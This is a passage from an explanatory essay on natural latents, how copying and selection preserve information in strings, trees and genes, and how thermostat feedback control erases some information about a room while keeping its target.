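The bias is a perfect mediator, and the median is almost perfectly redundant. Carol can read the first batch's median directly from that batch. If she has only the second batch, she can usually guess it, because a coin that favours heads will nearly always produce a majority of heads both times. Wentworth and Lorell calculated that her remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits, and they check this with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is seriously in doubt only for the roughly 6 percent of possible coins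 whose bias is within 0.03 of one half. The uncertainty for those coins is about 1 bit, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits. The two medians disagree about 1.8 percent of the time.

By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias can therefore determine the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This counts the redundancy error twice, but counting it once is enough because the first batch gives its own median exactly, so the limit drops to 0.058 bits. The true uncertainty is about 0.041 bits, so both bounds are correct but not tight.

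The median is not a natural latent, however, because it is a poor mediator. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for only one of them. If Carol knows that heads won the first batch, she still expects a first batch with 900 heads to go with a second batch of about 900. She could keep a more detailed summary of the first batch, but then the second batch would be a less reliable guide to it:

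| Summary of the first batch | Mediation error (bits) | Uncertainty after seeing only the second batch (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.9 | 0 |
| The median | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| The share of heads, in ten equal bands | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| The exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

No row has zeros in both columns. The ten bands are a reasonable compromise, and match what people usually mean when they say that a coin lands heads "about 70 percent of the time". With longer batches, Carol could use narrower bands. The errors would stay at about one bit, but the shared information would keep growing, to nearly 9 bits for batches of a million flips. The rounded bias is therefore a better natural latent with more data, because the errors are smaller relative to the information it explains.

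For a similar case, a die rolled 1,000 times, Wentworth and Lorell advise treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the last 500 as another. This is much better than treating every roll as a separate observable, because a single roll reveals very little about the die's bias and the errors in their theorem add up across observables.

### Translating between Alice and Bob

Suppose Alice has a natural latent. Because it is redundant, any mediator determines it, so it is the mediator with the least information. Because it mediates, it determines anything else we can work out from each observable separately, so it is also the redundant latent with the most information. If Bob has a natural latent too, his and Alice's determine each other and differ only in their labels. For example, Alice might use the share of heads and Bob the ratio of heads to tails, and either could convert one into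 the other.

Bob's latent doesn't have to be natural to determine Alice's. It only has to mediate, so it could include the coin's bias, the year on the coin and Bob's mood. Alice's natural latent isn't guaranteed to determine Bob's, though, and she could never work out his mood from it.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice can get this guarantee only if her latent satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob is free to choose X<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent. It satisfies the definition because once we know X<sub>1</sub>, learning it again can't help us predict X<sub>2</sub>. He could equally choose X<sub>2</sub>. If Alice wants a latent that every possible Bob can recover, it must therefore be recoverable from X<sub>1</sub> alone and from X<sub>2</sub> alone, as the redundancy condition requires.

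The observers at the basement window show what goes wrong without redundancy. The one with no concept of rain used the pavement, an observable, as a latent. Rain mediates perfectly, but only 90 of the 100 mornings with a wet pavement were rainy, and somebody who knows the state of the pavement is still uncertain about rain by 0.47 bits. The observer who believes in rain therefore has a perfectly good explanation that the other can't reconstruct. If they could see the whole street, the roofs and cars on each side alone would almost always reveal whether it had rained. Rain would then be close to a natural latent between the two sides, and another observer who explained everything the two sides had in common would need a concept that determined whether it had rained.

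Psychologists have a similar problem with factor analysis, which explains the correlations between test scores by hidden factors such as verbal ability. The factors mediate between the scores, but the scores need not determine the factors. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, treats the factor model as a minimal version of a generative neural network. He finds that some indeterminacy remains even when the analyst knows the number of factors and has fixed their rotation. Wentworth and Lorell give factor models as one case where scientists would like a principled way to choose their concepts.

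They also suggest that natural latents could help scientists judge which of their concepts will survive a change of theory. We don't know what latents future physicists will use, but if those latents explain all the interactions between two parts of the world that today's theory predicts correctly, they will determine any natural latent that today's physicists have found between those parts.

These results concern what Alice can guarantee if she has a natural latent. They don't show that real minds tend to learn natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell offer only informal reasons to think so. A system that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel benefits from sending the smallest mediator. A system that has to keep working when some of its inputs fail benefits from tracking redundant information. Both pressures favour natural latents when they exist.

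### When a natural latent exists

Suppose a dealer puts one card in each of two envelopes. The cards come from separate packs and always share a suit, but she draws their ranks independently. The suit is then an exact natural latent. We can learn it by opening either envelope, and once we know it, seeing one card doesn't help us predict anything more about the other.

Every exact natural latent has the same structure. Redundancy means that Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) with probability 1 for some functions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>, which is a deterministic constraint of the kind that appears in the Telephone theorem. Mediation adds that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given the value of the constraint. Conversely, if the observables have a deterministic constraint and are independent given its value, that value is a natural latent.

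We can picture this as a 52 × 52 table, with a row for each card that could be in the first envelope and a column for each card that could be in the second. The cells with nonzero probability form four separate blocks, one for each suit, and all cells within a block have the same probability. The natural latent is the label of the block.

A small change can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose the dealer mistakenly draws the second card from the whole pack 1 percent of the time. Every combination of cards is now possible, so the blocks merge into one, no informative quantity is certain to match, and there is no longer an exact natural latent. But the suit of the first card still mediates perfectly, and the second card leaves only about 0.08 bits of doubt about it. The suit works as well as before for nearly all practical purposes, which is why Wentworth and Lorell needed theorems that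 allow for error.

Allowing for error also helps with the problem of finite distances. In many systems, after a certain time, one part of the state has almost certainly stayed the same while the rest has been thoroughly scrambled. The unchanged part is then an approximate natural latent between the earlier and later states. In a gas, energy is such a latent between states an hour apart, and temperature is one between well-separated regions.

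### A proof that failed and its replacement

The coin's exact bias is awkward for these definitions because neither batch of flips, being finite, can determine all its decimal places. Rounding the bias solves this problem, but Wentworth and Lorell originally defined redundancy more loosely instead. Their looser definition requires only that, once we have seen X<sub>1</sub>, seeing X<sub>2</sub> tells us nothing more about the latent, and vice versa. The errors are then I(Λ;X<sub>2</sub>|X<sub>1</sub>) and I(Λ;X<sub>1</sub>|X<sub>2</sub>). For Carol's coin, each is about half a bit.

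They call a latent that meets this looser condition, along with mediation, a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the stricter condition a deterministic natural latent. A reader of the 2025 post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* illustrated the difference with a bathroom mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples, depending on the temperature. After looking at the mirror, we may learn almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at our skin, but we still don't know the temperature. The temperature is a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic version would be something like "whether it is the kind of temperature at which mirrors fog". Another reader pointed out that the example only works if the mirror and the skin respond at roughly the same temperature.

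The looser definition weakens translation between Alice's and Bob's concepts. Alice could add the result of a private coin toss to her concept and still have a stochastic natural latent, but Bob could never know the result. In a March 2025 version of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell could therefore guarantee only that Alice's latent was a "stochastic function" of Bob's. Bob would know the right probabilities for her latent, but not necessarily its value.

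They hoped to show that the looser definition was unnecessary. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that, wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with an error not much larger. They would have been happy with an error two or three times as large. On 22 August they announced that they had proved it themselves, with an error about nine times as large.

The proof began with a step called resampling, which discards the value of a stochastic latent and draws a new one from the probabilities that X<sub>2</sub> gives for it. The new latent depends on the observables only through X<sub>2</sub>, so one of the two looser redundancy conditions holds exactly. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* claimed that the error on the other condition could grow at most ninefold. The rest of the proof improved the resampled latent as far as possible, then merged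 its overlapping values until it was a function of the observables.

The claim about resampling depended on the fact that the KL divergence between two very similar distributions behaves like the square of an ordinary distance. The proof could then treat resampling as three short steps. If each step has length √ε, the total distance is at most 3√ε, so the divergence is at most about 9ε. To make the distributions similar enough, the proof scaled everything down by replacing the latent with a constant most of the time.

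Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood had planned to try for the bounty, but they studied the proof instead and found a flaw in the scaling step. The shortcut is valid only if the ratio between corresponding probabilities approaches 1, and scaling the probabilities down leaves that ratio unchanged. For example, if probabilities of 2 percent and 1 percent shrink to 0.02 percent and 0.01 percent, they are closer together, but one is still twice the other.

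Gillen and Harwood had noticed the problem when they found a case where resampling multiplied the error by more than 10, although the proof set a maximum of 9. Gillen spent a full day looking for a numerical mistake. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and had also attributed them to rounding error. Further work produced examples in which the error grows without limit, so no larger constant could make the claim true. At that point Wentworth and Lorell thought it more than 80 percent likely that they had found a fatal flaw in a large part of their theory.

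The flaw did not affect their two main theorems. The proof that a mediator determines a redundant latent uses the stricter definition from the start and involves no resampling. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* had given essentially the same proof in 2024. The converse needs only the observation that Bob could choose X<sub>1</sub> or X<sub>2</sub>. But they no longer knew whether the stricter definition covered every case the looser one did. They had also hoped to search datasets for stochastic natural latents, which are easier to test for, and then calculate the corresponding deterministic constraint. Without the result, they could not be sure that constraint existed.

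The result could still be true even though one approach to proving it had failed. Gillen and Harwood (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, searched numerically for a distribution in which the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one, measuring each by the sum of its three errors. With two possible values for each observable, the deterministic total was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic total. With three values, the largest reliable ratio was about 1.79. They almost proved the result for the simplest symmetrical case but had no good leads on a general proof.

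On 11 August 2026 Lorell published a proof of the conjecture. He had spent about a month getting large language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof establishes that for any two observables with finitely many values, some function of them has a total deterministic error of at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error of any latent. Lorell didn't try to explain the proof in ordinary prose. The main risk with such a proof is that the computer may have verified something slightly different from the intended claim. A reader who had independently written the conjecture in Lean checked that the proof also established that version.

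The theorem's constant is too large to help with Carol's coin. The coin's exact bias has a total stochastic error of about 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 1,771 bits. An empty summary has an error of only 3.9 bits. A constant of 2 would guarantee a much better latent than the empty summary, and the ten bands, with a total error of about 1.4 bits, would meet that guarantee. Readers used AI systems to lower the constant to 698 and later to 96, which is still far too large. One of them also found a case that requires a constant of at least about 1.95, so the constant can't go below that.

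It also matters that the theorem adds the errors together, because a version that required the deterministic latent to mediate as well as the stochastic one would be false. Suppose an observer notes the state of the pavement on a random 1 percent of mornings and otherwise writes nothing. The note is a stochastic latent between pavement and umbrella, with a mediation error very slightly below the full 0.32 bits and a redundancy error of less than 0.01 bits. Any function of pavement and umbrella that mediates even that well has redundancy errors of at least 0.68 bits in total, around a hundred times the note's. The theorem still holds because the empty summary has a total error of 0.32 bits, about the same as the note's.

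### How much the observers must already share

The translation theorem assumes that Alice and Bob's predictions agree exactly, which real observers' predictions never do. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to extend the theorem to observers whose predictions agree only approximately, but found in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that such observers' natural latents may not agree even approximately.

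Two observers' summaries can disagree even when the KL divergence between their predictions is relatively small. Suppose Alice and Bob are about to read two files, each containing a million binary digits. Alice is certain that the files are identical copies of a random string. Bob thinks they are almost certainly unrelated, but gives a probability of 1 in 2<sup>50</sup> that they are copies. The KL divergence of Bob's predictions from Alice's is 50 bits, which is tiny compared with the million bits in each file. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire string, and Bob's is essentially nothing, because under his model the files share less than a billionth of a bit on average.

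One reader doubted that this was a defect, since a small amount of decisive evidence often should change how we divide up the world. If Alice and Bob saw that the first 100 digits of the files matched, Bob would become almost certain that the files were copies, and the two would then agree. This seems a fair reply when the evidence will arrive, but it doesn't help Alice if she needs to understand Bob now. Someone who combines several models into a weighted mixture also has a partial remedy. If a latent stays natural when the weights change, it is also approximately natural in each model.

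Alice and Bob also need to divide the data in the same way. If Carol separates her 2,000 flips into odd-numbered and even-numbered ones, she gets the same natural latent as before. But if she takes the first flip as one observable and the remaining 1,999 as the other, the two share only about 0.28 bits. The bias still mediates perfectly between them, but it is far from redundant, because the first flip tells her very little about it. Wentworth and Lorell assume without proof that the observers can agree on a suitable division.

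Bob's latent can also fail to mediate between the two batches of flips. If he has never thought about why the batches resemble each other, his mediation error is the full 3.9 bits, and the theorem puts no useful limit on how badly he might misunderstand Alice. Even when his latent determines hers, somebody still has to identify the relevant concept of Bob's and work out how to translate it into Alice's.

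The most common obstacle is probably that no good natural latent exists. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* considers two latents that are available for any pair of observables X and Y. One is constant, and its only error is the mutual information I(X;Y). The other copies an observable. If it copies X, it mediates perfectly, and its only error is H(X|Y). An observer can therefore always reduce the error to the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). For the pavement and the umbrella these are 0.32, 0.68 and 0.68 bits, so the constant latent, which amounts to having no concept, has a smaller error than a copy of either observable.

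In many of the small examples that Gillen and Harwood tested, the best deterministic latent was hardly better than the better of the constant and the copy. This doesn't imply that natural latents are rare in larger systems. If two files have the same first half and unrelated second halves, the shared half is an exact natural latent, although the constant and the copy both do badly. But when two things resemble each other only loosely, with no quantity that we can reliably read off from both, Alice and Bob can each explain the resemblance perfectly even though Bob's explanation doesn't determine Alice's.

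## Genes and copied strings: how copying preserves information

Information passed down a single line of noisy copiers fades, but information that branches into many copies can last forever, even if no copy is exact. Wentworth's example in *The Telephone Theorem* is a piece of string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match its length and throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece, and so on. Each cut has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s.

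A single piece in generation n contains the errors of all its ancestors, so its length differs from the original with variance ns². If s is 1 millimetre, a piece from the hundredth generation is typically wrong by about a centimetre. The average length of a whole generation is much more accurate:

1. Each piece has exactly two copies, so without new errors the average of generation k would equal the average of generation k − 1.
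2. Generation k has 2<sup>k</sup> pieces with independent new errors. The average of those errors has variance s²/2<sup>k</sup>.
3. The average of generation n is therefore the original length plus n independent errors, whose variances add up to s²/2 + s²/4 + … + s²/2<sup>n</sup> = s²(1 − 2<sup>−n</sup>).

This total never reaches s², so the average length in any generation is at least as good a guide to the original as one direct copy. Suppose the original came from a stock of strings whose lengths have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres. The first generation's average carries about 3.8 bits about the original length, and later averages never carry less than 3.3. If each piece had only one copy, about half a bit would be left after 100 generations, and the loss would continue.

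The example is consistent with the Telephone theorem, which requires a deterministic constraint only in the limit. Successive averages are never exactly equal, but by the tenth generation the next average typically differs by only 0.02 millimetres. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit does so by averaging out independent errors, as this one does.

### Copying a bit down a tree

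Copying errors do less damage to string lengths than to bits, because a string's copies are, on average, as long as the original. Suppose a bit is +1 or −1, and each of its b copies has a chance e of flipping. The average value of a copy is 1 − 2e times its parent's value, so each generation moves the population closer to an even split.

If we add up all b<sup>n</sup> copies in generation n, the expected total is (b(1 − 2e))<sup>n</sup> times the original bit. Random scatter in the total grows at least as fast as b<sup>n/2</sup>, so the original bit stands out only if b(1 − 2e)² is greater than 1. Harry Kesten and Bernt Stigum found this threshold in 1966 while studying populations with several types of individual, according to *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022).

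For later generations to preserve information about the original bit, the flip rate must be below about 14.6 percent with two copies per generation. With ten copies it can be as high as 34 percent, and with one copy the information is eventually lost at any flip rate above zero. If the bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping each time it is copied, almost no information about the original remains after 1,000 steps down a single line. But if every copy is itself copied twice, someone who sees all of a later generation and knows its family tree can identify the original bit correctly about 99 percent of the time, however late that generation is.

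Above the threshold, counting the copies is enough to recover the bit. Below it, no method can recover the bit if every parent has the same number of copies, as Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov showed in 1995. In *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model* (2000), Evans, Kenyon and colleagues extended the result to trees that branch unevenly. They estimate the original bit by weighting each final copy by the electric current that would reach it if the tree were a circuit fed at the root. A copy on a sparse branch generally counts for more than one with many close relatives. These results assume that a flip from +1 to −1 is as likely as the reverse. According to *Reconstruction for the Asymmetric Ising Model on Regular Trees* (2017), the threshold is still exact if the two rates are roughly equal.

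DNA has four letters instead of two values. Suppose each copy keeps its parent's letter with probability λ and otherwise gets a letter at random. Information about the original letter survives if bλ² is greater than 1, where b is the number of copies made from each parent. With two copies, this means a mutation rate below about 22 percent. *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition* explains that when bλ² is less than 1, a count of how many copies have each letter contains no information about the original. But *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (Lee, 2026) reviews results showing that with five or more letters, the pattern of letters on the tree can still contain information about it.

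Lee proves that when the alphabet is extremely large, bλ only has to be greater than 1. With so many labels, unrelated copies almost never get the same one by chance, so a label that turns up on two separate branches almost certainly came from their common ancestor. When bλ > 1, each parent has more than one faithful copy on average, so an unbroken line of faithful copies can go on forever.

These theorems describe what biologists do when they infer an extinct ancestor's genes from its living descendants. Polyanskiy (2020), in *Information and inference on trees*, treats the two problems as equivalent. But the theorems don't explain how organisms keep their genes in working order. First, populations can't multiply forever. The hundredth generation of strings would have about 10<sup>30</sup> pieces. In a population of steady size, each parent leaves one surviving copy on average, so b is 1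 and even rare errors eventually erase the record. Second, a cell uses the genes it inherits, without comparing them with those of the whole population and taking the average.

### Selection and error correction

Genes last because organisms with damaged copies leave fewer descendants. In 1966, the biologist George C. Williams defined a gene as any hereditary information with a selection bias, for or against it, "equal to several or many times its rate of endogenous change" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction*, 2001). This means natural selection must act on the information faster than copying errors and reshuffling alter it.

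Suppose bacteria with one version of a gene leave 1 percent more offspring than bacteria with a damaged version, and that copying damages the good version one time in 100,000. The damaged share rises to about 0.1 percent, where selection removes damaged copies as fast as mutation makes them. In general, this share is roughly the mutation rate divided by the good version's advantage. If that advantage were only as large as the mutation rate, the good version would disappear.

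Under Williams's definition, what counts as a gene depends on how the organism reproduces. Sexual reproduction breaks up an organism's full set of genes in every generation, and no selection bias could be several times that rate, so the full set doesn't count as a gene. A short stretch of DNA can survive thousands of generations intact, so it can count as one. In a species without sex, the whole genome might count as a single gene. The definition doesn't mention DNA, and Williams called genes "cybernetic abstractions".

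Selection and the average length of the strings preserve different information. Suppose two populations start with different versions of a gene, the same version is better for both, and mutations occasionally turn each version into the other. Eventually nearly all members of both populations will have the better version, and nobody will be able to tell from the gene which version each population started with. The surviving information is mainly about what works in that environment. Information about the ancestor lasts only where selection barely favors one version over another, or where a population that has any one version is unlikely to switch to another.

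Accurate copying leaves fewer errors for selection to remove. DNA consists of two strands, and each letter on one pairs with a particular letter on the other, A with T and C with G. To copy the molecule, a cell separates the strands and builds a new partner for each, one letter at a time. Each new molecule keeps only half of the old material, but it preserves the order of the letters. Enzymes check the new letters as they are added, and others later repair mismatched pairs. In the bacterium *E. coli*, this leaves a few errors for every ten billion letters copied.

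Repair is possible because a letter can have only four values. Limiting the strings to certain lengths would help in the same way. Suppose the original was a whole number of centimetres long, and each person rounds the length of the string in front of them to the nearest centimetre before cutting a copy. If the cutting errors have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the next person will round to the wrong length only when a cut is off by more than 5 millimetres, which happens about once in 1.7 million cuts. A single line of copies would then almost certainly keep the right length for 100 generations, without anyone averaging anything. If every length were allowed, the next person couldn't tell that a string was 3 millimetres too long.

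### Eigen's error threshold

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a sequence selection can protect. Suppose one sequence of L letters multiplies σ times as fast as all its mutants, and each letter has a chance u of being miscopied. A copy is exact with probability (1 − u)<sup>L</sup>. The favoured sequence persists only if its advantage makes up for its inexact copies:

σ(1 − u)<sup>L</sup> > 1, or approximately L < ln(σ)/u

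For a tenfold advantage and an error rate of 0.001 per letter, the limit is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 letters. If we ignore the rare mutations that restore the original sequence, its share of the population settles at (σ(1 − u)<sup>L</sup> − 1)/(σ − 1):

| Length in letters | Copies that are exact | Share of the population with the favoured sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 30% |
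| 2,000 | 14% | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 0.02% |

Beyond the limit, the population becomes a changing mix of mutants, even though the favoured sequence would still multiply ten times as fast as any of them. Raising its advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only doubles the limit, to 4,600 letters, whereas reducing the error rate by a factor of ten multiplies the limit by ten, to 23,000. At the error rate of *E. coli*, a 1 percent advantage would protect about 30 million letters, several times the length of its genome.

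Eigen's condition is closely related to the one for very large alphabets. If we treat the whole sequence as a single label, it persists when its line of exact copies can sustain itself against the competition. This condition is much stricter than the threshold for separate letters. At an error rate of 0.001, a biologist with the full family tree of an endlessly doubling population could work out nearly every letter of the ancestor, even if the sequence were far longer than 2,300 letters and hardly any living copy matched it. This wouldn't help the organisms, because each needs a working sequence of its own.

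The model assumes that every mutation removes the whole advantage. Many real mutations make no difference, so selection can preserve a gene's function in a longer sequence than the formula allows. The limit still creates a puzzle about the origin of life. If molecules copied themselves without enzymes and got one letter in 100 wrong, a tenfold advantage would protect only about 230 letters, probably too few to encode an enzyme that could copy more accurately.

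### A physical definition of information

Mutual information applies to any two things that vary together, including a toaster and the air around it. Genes seem to involve something more specific, heritable information, which passes from a structure to its copies and influences what they do. van der Wijngaart (2024), in *Where are the bits in atoms?*, proposes to define information in general this way. He draws a network of physical structures, with an arrow from one to another if the first actively helped to create the second. A template is a structure that helps to create another without changing in the process. Two structures are variants of information if they meet three conditions:

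- One of them is an ancestor of the other in the network.
- The same templates replicate both.
- The same templates translate both into some further product.

Two versions of a bacterial gene meet all three conditions. One arose from the other by mutation, the same enzymes copy both, and the same machinery turns both into proteins. The temperature of a gas doesn't qualify, although it lets us predict a great deal. Van der Wijngaart treats information about a thing as a separate structure from the thing itself, so no information about a gas exists until something like a thermometer records it. A chair counts as information only while there are people who can copy it and vary its design.

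He measures information by its evolutionary fitness, the number of copies that come out of a process divided by the number that went in. This is very different from counting bits. A short chain letter that everyone forwards would score higher than a unique manuscript.

Van der Wijngaart calls these hypotheses speculative and says they lack empirical validation. He suggests testing them first in cellular automata, which are simulated grids of simple cells. Some of his examples fit badly. He counts fossil bones as information that has stopped evolving, but it's hard to see what replicates or translates a fossil. A more serious problem for anyone interested in natural abstractions is that the definition takes categories for granted. To say that one structure is a replica of another, we must already have decided which differences to ignore. Van der Wijngaart accepts that we can divide the same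 region of space into structures in many ways, and that different choices may reveal different causes. The natural abstraction hypothesis is supposed to explain why some divisions are better than others.

### Why lasting machines might need a recipe

Constructor theory, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed, supports a stronger conclusion about copying. It expresses the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. A constructor is anything that causes a transformation and remains able to cause it again, such as a catalyst or a car factory. In *Constructor Theory of Life*, Marletto (2014) uses the theory to ask how something as intricate as a bacterium can reproduce accurately when the laws of physics contain no design for bacteria.

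She assumes what she calls no-design laws. Under these laws, nature supplies unlimited amounts of simple ingredients, such as water and small organic molecules, but the ingredients can perform only simple tasks and never produce a good constructor for a complex one by themselves. Her argument then runs as follows, with a car factory as the example:

1. Nothing in nature makes cars on its own, so the factory must break the job into steps. To avoid needing a ready-made specialist for each step, it must keep breaking them down until they are simple enough to happen without a design.
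2. The machinery that carries out the steps isn't specific to cars. Something else in the factory must therefore specify which steps to perform and in what order. Marletto calls this the recipe.
3. Factories wear out. One that is to go on working indefinitely must replace both its machinery and its recipe. It can rebuild the machinery by following the recipe.
4. The recipe can't depend on a second recipe for its own replacement, because that one would need a third, and so on. The factory must copy it blindly, one small unit at a time.
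5. Errors build up unless the factory corrects them, so the units must have separate, discrete values.

A bacterium reproduces by using its DNA as a recipe, which the rest of the cell carries out. The mathematician John von Neumann had found that a machine can reproduce by using its instructions twice, once to build a new machine and once as text to copy into it. Marletto claims that accurate self-reproduction has to work this way under no-design laws, meaning laws of physics that have no biological designs built in.

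If the argument is right, accurate reproduction requires a copied recipe and is possible under such laws, provided they allow digital information to exist. The argument doesn't show that life is likely to begin. Marletto suggests that evolution could have started with short, badly copied strands of RNA, which are simple enough to form by chance. That explains how selection could start but not how the strands got past Eigen's limit.

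The conclusion applies only to complex things that maintain high accuracy indefinitely. Flames and whirlpools sustain themselves for a while without a recipe, but they are simple enough to arise from physics alone. Whether a self-maintaining system is also an agent is a separate question for the study of control.

Step 5 seems too strong as stated. Marletto writes that correcting errors would be "logically impossible" if every value in a continuum were allowed, yet the average length of the strings stays within about 1 millimetre of the original forever. If each piece had 101 copies instead of two, it would stay within about 0.1 millimetres. But the amount of string needed keeps growing. If a workshop kept only 100 pieces and cut each new set to the average of the last, the average would drift by about 1 millimetre after 100 generations and 10 millimetres after 10,000. Copying accurately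 forever with limited resources does seem to require discrete values, or at least a fixed standard to correct against.

Another doubt is whether DNA holds the whole recipe. Marletto allows the recipe to leave out steps that happen by themselves. Jose (2020), in *A framework for parsing heritable information*, argues that a fertilised egg or dividing cell also passes on an arrangement of molecules, which the genome constrains but doesn't determine. He compares this with a working version of von Neumann's machine, which has an instruction tape of 145,315 bits and a body of 6,329 parts. Each part can be in any of 32 states, so the body can hold up to 31,645 more bits. These needn't be additional facts, since the tape already describes the body, but the tape does nothing without a body. Jose also points to the Langton loop, a simpler self-copying pattern whose instructions circulate inside it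 instead of lying on a fixed tape.

Experiments haven't settled the matter. *Tests of constructor theory* (Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral, 2026) describes laboratory tests of other parts of the theory, but for life it only outlines possible experiments. One would expose organisms or artificial systems to heat, radiation or chemical damage and check whether those that deteriorate least contain the most "knowledge", meaning information that helps to keep itself in existence. The paper suggests capacity for error correction as one possible measure of knowledge, but that would make the result almost circular, since most biologists would already expect organisms that repair errors well to deteriorate slowly.

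### Whether a gene is a natural abstraction

Genetic information is highly redundant. A cheek swab and a blood sample from the same person each reveal nearly the whole genome, apart from rare mutations acquired during that person's life. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), which built on Williams's work, Richard Dawkins described a gene as "all replicas of a particular bit of DNA, distributed throughout the world". This is close to Wentworth's idea of information that we can recover from many separate places.

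Whether a DNA sequence mediates between two samples from the same person depends on which observables we compare. A gene's sequence accounts for almost everything shared by the letters of that gene in each sample, and is nearly an exact natural latent for them. When we compare the samples as a whole, even the full genome doesn't account for everything they share. Chemical marks on the DNA in either sample roughly indicate the person's age, so someone who knows the full genome can still learn about one sample from the other.

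The human genome is also large, at about 6 billion bits if each letter counts as two bits. That is much less information than a full description of a body would take, but far more than the handful of numbers that describe a gas.

The greatest difficulty is that a gene's effects depend on its surroundings. As Jose notes, most types of cell in the human body have the same genome, so we can't tell from the sequence alone whether a cell will behave like a neuron or a liver cell. Even a well-understood change in one gene can have different effects. One copy of the sickle-cell version of a haemoglobin gene protects against severe malaria but brings little benefit where there is no malaria, and two copies cause sickle-cell disease.

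The sequence is therefore an excellent summary for predicting what other copies of the gene look like, but only a partial abstraction for predicting what the gene does. Williams's definition of a gene also depends partly on the environment. If the environment changed so that every version of a sequence was equally useful, the sequence would no longer be a gene in his sense, even though the sequence itself had not changed.

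Different parts of a cell also respond to different summaries of the same gene. The enzymes that copy DNA must reproduce every letter. The machinery that makes proteins reads the letters in groups of three, and six of these groups add the same amino acid, leucine, so swapping one of the six for another doesn't change the protein's sequence. Jose generalizes this point by counting a difference between molecules as heritable information only if something in the organism can respond to it. By that standard, how much information a gene contains depends partly on the cell around it.

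### The dispute over genetic information

Philosophers disagree about whether genes contain information in any special sense. Shannon's measure applies to other causes just as it does to genes. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female. Temperature then carries information about sex just as the X and Y chromosomes do in humans, but few people would say that nest temperature contains instructions for making a turtle.

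According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scholars tend to agree that Shannon's theory isn't enough for biology. Some, including Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kim Sterelny, have argued that biologists need a semantic concept of information to describe genes, in which a sequence is about something. Semantic information, unlike a correlation, can be wrong, so we could say that a gene codes for an eye even in an embryo where no eye develops. But no account of semantic information is generally accepted. The biologist John Maynard Smith thought that biologists could keep using the concept anyway, because either an informal notion was good enough or a later theory would justify it.

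Paul Griffiths and Karola Stotz prefer a much narrower notion of information. They define "Crick information", after Francis Crick, as the specification of the order of amino acids in a protein. This specification is chemical, and the temperature of a turtle's nest doesn't provide it. Genes also don't carry Crick information for most of the traits people say they are for, such as eyes, because many developmental steps separate the order of amino acids in a protein from the trait.

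Requiring that heritable information be copied also excludes the nest, because one nest's temperature isn't a template for the next nest's. This requirement doesn't determine what a gene means, but Wentworth's theory doesn't depend on that, because a natural latent doesn't have to be about anything.

James Griesemer raises a problem that the theory can't avoid as easily. Defining genes as pure information lets biologists apply the same ideas to culture and computer programs, but it leaves out the matter and machinery that make inheritance work. Griesemer points out that such a theory no longer even implies that genes are inside organisms.

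## Bacteria and thermostats: how control and agency persist

A thermostat can keep a room at nearly the same temperature for years without copying anything. It measures the temperature, compares it with a target, and heats or cools the room to shrink the difference. Control theorists call this feedback. A simple thermostat follows the rule

x(t+1) = x(t) + k(r − x(t)) + noise

Here x(t) is the temperature at step t, r is the target, and k is the share of the gap between them that the thermostat closes in one step. The noise covers draughts, sunshine and people coming in. Suppose it is independent from step to step and has mean zero and standard deviation s.

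### What control erases and what it keeps

With k = 0.2, the rule becomes x(t+1) − r = 0.8(x(t) − r) + noise, so each step multiplies the gap by 0.8. After 20 steps, about 1 percent of the original gap remains (0.8<sup>20</sup>). A room that started 10 degrees too cold is then, on average, 0.12 degrees below the target. The effect of a burst of cold air from an open door fades at the same rate.

The target's effect on the temperature doesn't fade. After about 20 steps, when the initial gap between the two has become negligible, the temperature equals the target plus the latest noise, 0.8 of the noise one step earlier, 0.64 of the noise two steps earlier, and so on. If each step's noise has standard deviation s, the variances of these terms add up to s²(1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + …) = s²/0.36, so the combined standard deviation is s/0.6. From then on, you can estimate the target from a single thermometer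 reading with a typical error of about 1.67s.

Suppose s is 0.3 degrees, and that from room to room the starting temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the targets 2 degrees. Somebody who knows these figures, but not how this particular room started or what its target is, takes a single reading:

| Steps | Share of the original gap left | Bits about the starting temperature | Bits about the target |
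|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.0 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.06 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.0006 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.01% | 0.00000008 | 2.0 |

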